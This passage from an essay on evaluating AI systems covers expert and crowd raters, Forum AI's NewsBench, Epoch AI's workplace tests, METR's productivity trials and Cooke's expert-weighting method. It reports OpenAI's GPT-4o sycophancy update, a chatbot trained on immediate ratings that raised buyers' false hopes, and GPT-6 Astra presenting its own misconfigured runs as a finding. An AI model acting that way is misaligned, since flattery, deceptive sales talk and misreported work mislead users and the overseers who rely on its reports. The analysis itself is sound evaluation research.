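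The tasks differ, so this isn't evidence that credentials are worthless. Two legal memos that each took a day to write are harder to compare than two short replies, and two crowdworkers might agree about the memos only because both preferred the neater layout. The professionals may also disagree for good reasons that crowdworkers wouldn't notice. A fair test would give both groups the same items and check their answers against a known result.

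### Professionals who see outcomes and texts that have none

A credential doesn't show how much a professional sees of the results of their work, or whether they still practise. A surgeon who examines her patients a year after each operation can hold the same qualification as one who never sees his patients again. So can a lawyer who appears in court every week and one who has spent ten years running the firm's finances.

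Another question is how much of their professional experience raters can use when judging AI answers. Suppose a hospital doctor spends the day learning which of yesterday's decisions were right, then rates AI answers in the evening. On the ward she can see that a patient is pale or short of breath, but as a rater she has only the typed text. If she approves an answer that tells a man with stomach pain to wait until Monday, she won't learn what happened to him, and the case may have been invented.

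Without such feedback, rating fails one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skill. However many answers the doctor rates, she won't learn which of her approvals would have hurt someone. Raters do get feedback from the company. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers answered freelancers' questions in a shared chat room. For GDPval, they picked the task writers they considered best and promoted them to review other people's tasks. This can teach raters what the company wants, which helps with tone and format, but it can teach them only what the researchers already know about patients or clients.

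The doctor's experience on the ward may still make her a better rater. If she has seen a colleague miss an infection, she may notice that an AI answer includes no question about fever. This knowledge probably carries over well from patients to texts when the important facts are in the text, such as a dose and a kidney test, and badly when a decision depends on how the patient looks.

### What companies disclose about their raters

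The 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually open. OpenAI published its screening criteria, instructions and rater survey results, and Anthropic reported an agreement rate that it called poor. But Coyne finds that technical reports often explain the choice of raters only partly or not at all.

Product announcements tend to give large numbers. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that hundreds of physician advisers reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for ChatGPT for Clinicians. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, each adviser reviewed at least 700 on average. These totals don't show how long a review took, how many advisers still treat patients, or how often two advisers agreed about the same response.

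The facts that companies publicise about their raters are mostly marks of status, such as GDPval's list of famous employers and the 60 countries represented by HealthBench's physicians. These facts are easy to collect and reassure customers. Measuring raters' accuracy is expensive, and the results might be embarrassing.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Raters may not want their names published, and OpenAI removed information from GDPval's public tasks that could have identified the people who wrote them. But a company could describe its whole pool of raters without identifying anyone. It could report how many currently practise, how many people failed the entry test and what the test measured, how often raters agree on the same item, and how many of their ratings anyone has compared with a recorded outcome. No such comparison is possible for most of HealthBench's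 conversations.

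## Public figures and working staff as the standard for grading AI

Independent evaluators face the same choice of raters as AI companies, and two have chosen very differently. Forum AI grades chatbots' answers about news and politics by the standards of well-known former officials, journalists and academics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own office and grades the results as it would grade an employee's.

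### Forum AI's panel of public figures

Campbell Brown, a former television journalist who later ran news at Facebook, co-founded and leads Forum AI. According to AIChief, Forum AI's experts on geopolitics include the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Fareed Zakaria, former Secretary of State Antony Blinken, former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official.

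Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* accepts contract raters for technical work, but argues that a graduate student labelling political answers for cash will judge them differently from a journalist who has covered wars. That is surely true, and the journalist's advantage comes partly from proximity, because she has seen how accurate first reports from a battlefield turn out to be. But Forum AI looks for people whose judgment "society at large" trusts, which is a test of status.

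Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* says experts may be partisan but must be able to present views they reject fairly. Forum AI considers this more important than having equal numbers from each party. It also wants a mix of professions. On a disputed military strike, for example, a former policymaker may be best at reading the official statements, while an investigative journalist can tell which reports are first-hand.

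The experts must also have a public reputation to lose. Forum AI treats reputation both as a sign of expertise and as a protection against pressure. In Burgman's workshops, reputation was at best a weak sign of expertise. It is more plausible as a protection, because outsiders can look up a former Speaker's interests but not an anonymous rater's.

Prominent people also have past decisions to defend. Blinken was Secretary of State when the United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. If he graded a chatbot's answer about the withdrawal, he would be judging his own work, and the circus performers in Berg's study were too optimistic when they judged theirs.

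Forum AI's most ambitious principle is that its experts collectively reason better than current AI systems about hard political questions. It argues that they know which sources to trust and when a neat answer is misleading. This may be right, and Forum AI could test it on breaking news. During a crisis, the panel and several models would each mark which reports were credible, and months later someone would compare their answers with what investigators had established.

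### From the panel's views to an AI judge

A panel of busy public figures can't read thousands of answers, so Forum AI trains AI judges to imitate the panel. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the procedure. Staff first hold long sessions with the experts about what makes a good answer and turn what they hear into grading criteria. The experts then apply the criteria to real chatbot answers while staff look for ambiguous wording and for cases where two experts disagree. Staff rewrite the criteria and repeat the test until the experts grade consistently. Finally, engineers tune the AI judges on the experts' grades and reasoning until the judges' grades closely match the experts'.

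The retina specialists settled their disagreements photograph by photograph. Forum AI instead revises the criteria, which can increase agreement simply by making the question easier. Suppose experts keep disagreeing about whether answers give "the strongest argument on each side". If staff change this to "an argument from each side", the experts will agree more often, but an answer that pairs a strong argument with a weak one will now pass.

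Forum AI accepts that some disagreement will remain. It wants its judges to capture the "central tendency" of expert opinion. It refers the hardest cases to the panel and its own leadership team, so its managers have a say in some of the most contested verdicts.

### What 86% agreement measures

Forum AI used these judges for NewsBench, an audit it released ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Forum AI gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the judges graded 12,542 answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality. The judges had reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus, below the goal of roughly 90% that AIChief gives.

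That figure measures how closely the judges match the panel. Their accuracy also depends on how often the panel is right. Suppose every verdict is a yes or a no and the panel is right 80% of the time. A judge that differs from the panel on 14% of answers would be right 94% of the time if it differed only where the panel is wrong, 66% if it differed only where the panel is right, and about 72% if the differences fell at random (0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 ≈ 0.72).

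As with HealthBench's physicians, some of the agreement could be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. If the panel would also fail that share, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the panel about 76% of the time.

A single overall figure also doesn't show where the judges go wrong. If they reversed the panel's verdict on a random 14% of answers, they would report factual errors in 14% of the answers from a chatbot that made none. ChatGPT's measured error rate was only 9%, so either the judges agree with the panel more often about facts than about other things, or they overlook more errors than they invent.

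A panel drawn from both parties doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior Democrats and Republicans said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. An AI judge tuned to match that consensus would have given lower scores to chatbot answers that questioned it.

### Factual errors and political balance

About 30% of the answers in NewsBench contained at least one factual error, and anyone with the right document can confirm many of these errors. A Gemini answer gave the increase in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotes about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although the source had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Because such mistakes are easy to check, these results don't depend much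 on who sat on the panel.

The ranking of the chatbots is harder to interpret, because an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. The share of answers with an error was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and its errors are independent, about 10% of its answers will contain an error if they make five claims each, and about 40% if they make 25. A difference in length alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between ChatGPT and Claude. Comparing errors per claim would be fairer, though a reader who relies on the whole answer cares whether any of it is false.

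Some of the factual verdicts also required interpretation. Grok wrote that American assessments had found no effective Iranian navy or air force still operating. Forum AI counted this as an error because public reporting described Iran's forces as degraded rather than erased, but a navy can have ships left and still not be effective.

Judgments of balance depend far more on the panel. By Forum AI's count, ChatGPT's neutrality failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. A panel of American Democrats and Republicans will tend to put the middle between those two parties. A European panel might put it elsewhere, which would change the 16 to 1 ratio even if ChatGPT's answers stayed the same. The contrast between Grok and the other chatbots is more reliable, because the same judges graded all four.

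One of Forum AI's tests depends less on agreement about where the political middle is. Each chatbot was given two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini passed. ChatGPT endorsed whichever statement it received, which is inconsistent by any standard. Grok took the right-wing side both times, so a grader can fail it only by having a view about what a neutral answer would contain.

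Forum AI's main finding is that an answer about the midterms has a 90% chance of a material flaw, meaning a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Only about a third of answers on topics relevant to voters contained a factual error. If that rate holds for midterm questions, more than half of the midterm answers were flawed only in their balance or their sources. Anyone can count citations to state-controlled outlets, but whether one is a flaw depends on the question. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. That is hard to defend, but the paper would be a reasonable source for what the Chinese government wants people to think.

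### When no outcome can settle the question

Forum AI's best argument concerns questions like the one about voter ID laws. No later event will show whether an answer was fair to both sides, so nobody can choose raters by their track record. Its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* proposes a bipartisan team of independent experts. If Blinken and McCarthy both find an answer fair, a voter from either party has some reason to believe it isn't propaganda.

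An AI company can't easily offer that reassurance about its own product. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025), Brown complained that major companies had declared their systems unbiased based on internal reviews. Forum AI isn't entirely independent either. It offers to help produce training data and AI judges for developers, so it could end up grading models it helped train.

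In Coyne's terms, the panel would have authority rather than provide evidence, though Coyne would give that role to a random selection of the public. A panel of public figures would instead need people's trust, like an arbitrator whom both sides accept, and fame doesn't guarantee trust. McCarthy lost the speakership in 2023 when eight members of his own party voted to remove him. Forum AI could test whether the panel has that trust by showing Democratic and Republican voters the answers its judges passed and asking whether they seem fair. If most voters on both sides said yes, that would be better evidence of legitimacy than the panel's credentials.

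### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI's method began when a researcher, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do his job. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* calls the approach "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks". AI failed all of Ho's tasks, and in October 2026 Epoch extended the test to his colleagues' work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

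Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model's score is the share of rubric items it met, using the same items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch could hand the task over to a model that scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but this doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. They may have met the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

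*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the successors to both leaders. None reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

Those two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Models with similar overall scores can still differ in how well they do particular kinds of work. Lee found this in the previous generation of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

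### Faults that Epoch's graders found

One of the October tasks included a pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, a cap on how much text a model may produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An eminent reader who had never run such an experiment might have believed the report, but a researcher who runs them every week would suspect the budget and could check by raising it and rerunning the experiment.

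Other faults involved taste and priorities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still crammed so much into a chart that its point was hard to see, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a good reason for Epoch to grade by hand.

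### How far Epoch's results extend

Grading by hand is slow, so the test has few tasks. Suppose the November study had 11 tasks, as October's did, and the gap between the two leading models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 34. Fable 5.2 would probably be the better model for Epoch's work, but its lead could be negligible or very large.

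The choice of tasks also makes AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of Epoch's work they take over.

Epoch's staff may mark down a sound analysis because it isn't how they would have done it, just as the grant reviewers favoured research close to their own. One person's habits could also have a large influence. In a similar project, advertised in Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, one researcher would choose the tasks, design the rubrics and assess the models. A preference for one model's style could explain the 17-point gap between the two models, but a general bias against AI work can't easily do so, because it would lower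 both scores.

Other people's tasks can produce a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It also reports that Astra is bad at software engineering. The two rankings are compatible, because a model can be better at designing chips and worse at writing Epoch's research reports.

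The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of paid work, covering freelance projects from architecture to animation. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI submission with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. Epoch doesn't have to imagine a client's judgment, because Epoch itself would use the work.

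### Claims each method can support

Epoch's staff are the right people to judge whether Epoch would accept a piece of work, because they make that decision as part of their jobs. On this question, agreeing with them is nearly the same as being correct. The November study is therefore good evidence that none of the six models could take over the tested tasks unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at research and design work elsewhere, and it can't show how either would do in a law firm. Mantell and Stewart quote the researchers' suitably narrow conclusion that current models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch".

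NewsBench supports the claim that popular chatbots often get checkable facts wrong, and that Grok's answers lean further right than the other three chatbots' by this panel's standards. It doesn't show how far any chatbot is from a position that people outside the panel would recognise as neutral, or that famous experts grade better than people who work with the subject every day. To test whether they do, Forum AI could have local election officials, state insurance analysts and working reporters grade the same answers without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where the two groups disagreed about a fact, such as a voter registration deadline, Forum AI could check the official record.

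## What people who use AI every day notice and miss

Epoch AI grades models' work slowly and by hand, but most people who grade AI do it with one click while using it, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT users can give any answer. Those clicks probably contributed to an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered people.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

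OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model with several reward signals that score its answers. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

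OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal can change which answer wins. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell homemade candles. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a gushing one 7, so the frank answer wins on that signal alone. Users' clicks give the frank answer 5 and the gushing one 8. If clicks get 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 and the gushing one scores 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3, so training favours the gushing answer.

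OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It thought several changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' clicks had probably made the shift larger. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the clicks may not have been the main cause.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. But this test measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter from their clicks will also do well in the test.

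OpenAI also had expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model before its release. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it chose the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

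Both groups were close to the model, but the testers could compare it with earlier versions and knew what OpenAI wanted from it. Researchers uncovered the neonatal nurses' cues by asking about particular incidents, and OpenAI could likewise have asked its testers to pick out the answers that bothered them. Seeing thirty warm answers side by side might have made the problem obvious, even though a single one is hard to object to.

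According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using a model built for long tasks ran into failures that its evaluations hadn't covered. The company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

Like the Challenger engineers' warnings, these are known because they turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had misgivings about an update that then caused no trouble. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when user tests look good. If it also recorded testers' misgivings before each launch, it could find out how much weight they deserve.

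Users also helped to expose the flattery. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model. So users could tell that the model was flattering them, but clicks on single answers were a poor way to learn this from them.

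### Approval before the consequences

The would-be candle seller can click thumbs-up within a minute, months before learning whether anyone wants the candles. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually discover that the advice was bad, but often they don't.

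In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over a moral judgment or personal decision. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average.

Approval was well below average in conversations where a user had let Claude take over a decision and the harm had already happened. Some people, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, approval stayed above average. Most of these users showed no regret, even after ending relationships or losing money.

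The low ratings partly follow from the method, because the researchers often recognised harm by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The high ratings from misled users are more informative. Asking them a month later would have helped only if something had corrected their false belief by then. Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

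Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct for this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, such as a request for a verdict on someone's partner, and had the model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose took over the user's judgment about as often as unselected answers did. The model didn't favour these answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't filter them out either.

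Other effects appear outside the chat, and a user may never connect them with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). When participants could choose between styles of AI response, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. In a three-week study, people who talked to a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social lives. A user who now finds her friends less understanding has little reason to go back and change a thumbs-up she gave the AI.

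Mood right after a conversation is also a poor guide. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a randomized study, people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. This effect faded over repeated sessions, and participants' psychological and social health did not improve.

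### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Software developers seem better placed than chatbot users to judge AI, because they can see whether the code works and how long it took. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

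Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their time on each one. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the study.

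The table shows each group's belief about a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 | 57 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | 43 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | 39 |
| Measured result | 119 | |

The developers also overestimated how much time AI would save, though by less than the experts did. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After weeks of direct experience, the developers' estimate had moved 4 of the 43 percentage points between their forecast and the measured result.

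Yet these developers were fairly good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Feedback probably explains the difference. Skilled intuition requires quick, clear feedback, which the developers got about the length of their tasks but not about the effect of AI. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI learns that it took two hours, but never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

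Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were giving up speed to make the work easier.

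The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased their records. But they believed AI was saving them time, so any bias probably made it look faster. The study also covered large, mature projects that the developers knew extremely well, where an assistant helps least. METR warned that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

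### Later tools and later estimates

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and METR's newer evidence suggests a speedup. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

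Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. Held-back tasks may have been a milder problem in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of that trial.

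By February 2026, METR had concluded that recent models speed developers up substantially, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much. So the developers' belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later. That doesn't show their judgment improved, since they held much the same belief when it was false.

Developers may be better at telling which tasks AI will help with than at predicting how much time it will save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and estimated that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had predicted a substantial saving. A developer's sense that AI suits one task better than another may therefore be worth recording, even if their predictions in minutes aren't.

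People's estimates of their own gains have meanwhile become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

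METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more cautious. METR also examined the seven people who reported the most extreme gains. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

For future surveys, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. NASA's managers are a reason to be careful with that advice, as are the outside experts in the 2025 trial, who were further off than the developers. But a manager may see extra work that a developer doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive but did not increase the output of finished software as much. After firms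 adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments and sent more of it back for revision. The developer who used AI saw the time saved, but much of the extra work fell on the reviewer.

### Rating the same advice twice

If the problem is that people rate AI before they know how things turned out, their ratings should change once they know. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping advice.

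A customer's immediate rating of a chatbot depends on what she expects to happen, and the chatbot influences what she expects. Suppose she wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. An honest chatbot tells her that none has 8K, so she buys nothing and ends up at 0. A dishonest one tells her that a set has it. If she is 90% sure this is true, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the dishonest chatbot higher. Once the television arrives, she is at −1 and would rate the honest chatbot higher. Training on immediate ratings therefore teaches a chatbot to raise customers' hopes, while training on ratings given after delivery teaches it to be accurate.

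The researchers trained one version of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirements. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

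| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

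People gave the ratings in this test, but in training a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes work even if they are somewhat inaccurate, because the simulation doesn't include the chatbot's sales talk and so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. That removes one incentive to mislead, but a simulated outcome is still a prediction, and a simulator that wrongly predicts a cheap television will last ten years will reward bad advice. Shopping is also an easy case, since a product either has 8K or it doesn't. Simulating the results of a career change would be much harder.

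### What raters need to see, and when

People can work closely with AI on a task without seeing the outcome. Chatbot users read every word of the advice, and METR's developers worked with AI for hours, but neither group saw what they needed to judge the AI's help. The information they needed depends on what the AI did.

| What the AI did | What the user sees at first | What a rater needs to see | When |
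|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a product | A confident description | Whether it does what the buyer wanted | After some use |
| Drafted a personal message | Fluent text | The reply, and whether the sender still stands by the message | Days later |
| Wrote code | Code that runs | Reviewers' corrections, and how long similar tasks take without AI | After review |
| Confirmed a suspicion | Agreement | An independent check of the facts | As soon as possible, because waiting alone won't reveal the mistake |

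A developer can't compare coding with and without AI on her own, however long she waits. Someone has to randomly assign similar tasks to each condition, as METR did, and then show her the difference.

Knowing the outcome can also mislead a rater, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with a mild cough to rest at home, and five of them have pneumonia. If raters see only those five cases, they will rate the advice poorly, and training will push the chatbot towards sending all 1,000 people to hospital. Raters also need to see the 995 who recovered at home. A developer would therefore do better to choose conversations at random and contact those users after a fixed time than to rely on users who come back to complain.

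The first rating would still be worth collecting. If early and late ratings mostly agree for some kind of question, the developer can keep using the early ones, which are cheaper. But the developer would have to repeat that check after each round of training. In the shopping experiment, immediate ratings tracked the real value of advice from the chatbot trained on later ratings, but had no significant relationship with the real value of advice from the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

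## Choosing and weighting raters by measured accuracy

A developer that records outcomes can use them to test its raters as well as its AI systems. It can give every candidate the same questions with known answers, then weight the professor's and the nurse's judgments according to their results. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the late 1980s. Panels of scientists and engineers have used it to estimate risks from nuclear reactors, contaminated food and a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

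### How Cooke's method works

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure, which begins with an analyst writing test questions from the experts' own field. The experts shouldn't know the answers, but the analyst must know them or be able to find them out soon. For example, a hospital that wants to forecast next year's emergency transfers might ask its experts how many transfers another hospital had last month, if that hospital's figures are unpublished.

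Experts answer the test questions and the real ones in the same format, giving a low, middle and high number for each. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, from lowest to highest.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. With M test questions, the analyst works out the share of true answers that fell in each interval (s₁ to s₄), compares it with the expected share (p₁ to p₄), and calculates

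D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the results depart from the pattern. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers fall in the four intervals. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might get 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a score of about 0.002.

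Experts could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score. This measures how much an expert's answer narrows the possibilities, compared with treating every value in the plausible range as equally likely. For a percentage, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here is how that works for three invented experts.

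| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, wide ranges | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.457 | 50% |
| Less well calibrated, narrower ranges | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.445 | 49% |
| Overconfident, very narrow ranges | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | Under 1% |

Narrow ranges can't make up for the overconfident expert's poor calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands and information scores vary much less. Analysts usually also give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. They then use the weights to combine the experts' probability distributions, and score the combined forecast on the test questions as if it came from another expert. If equal weights score best, they can use those.

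### Performance weights and equal weights

Giving everyone equal weight takes much less work, because it requires no test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared it with weighting by measured accuracy in 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, although the organisers had vetted them all for expertise.

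To make the comparison fair, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of a study's test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies when scored by calibration times information. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

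Weighting helps less when you only need a single best guess. Simply averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors that were typically 65% larger than those of the performance-weighted forecast, and 46% larger than those of a forecast that combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, and performance weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. Even that figure may overstate the benefit of weighting, because this comparison seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

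The 12% figure is a better guide to what the weights usually add than the larger gap Cooke (2025) reports for the same 49 studies in *Wisdom or Madness*. There, the average error was 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. A few enormous errors dominate such averages, and Cooke shows that the averages don't converge as more forecasts are added.

The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which should make little difference if no member is consistently better than the others. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of the typical shuffled panel. Luck alone would produce this in about half of the studies. The researchers estimate that the experts didn't really differ in about a fifth of the panels.

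### Objections to the method

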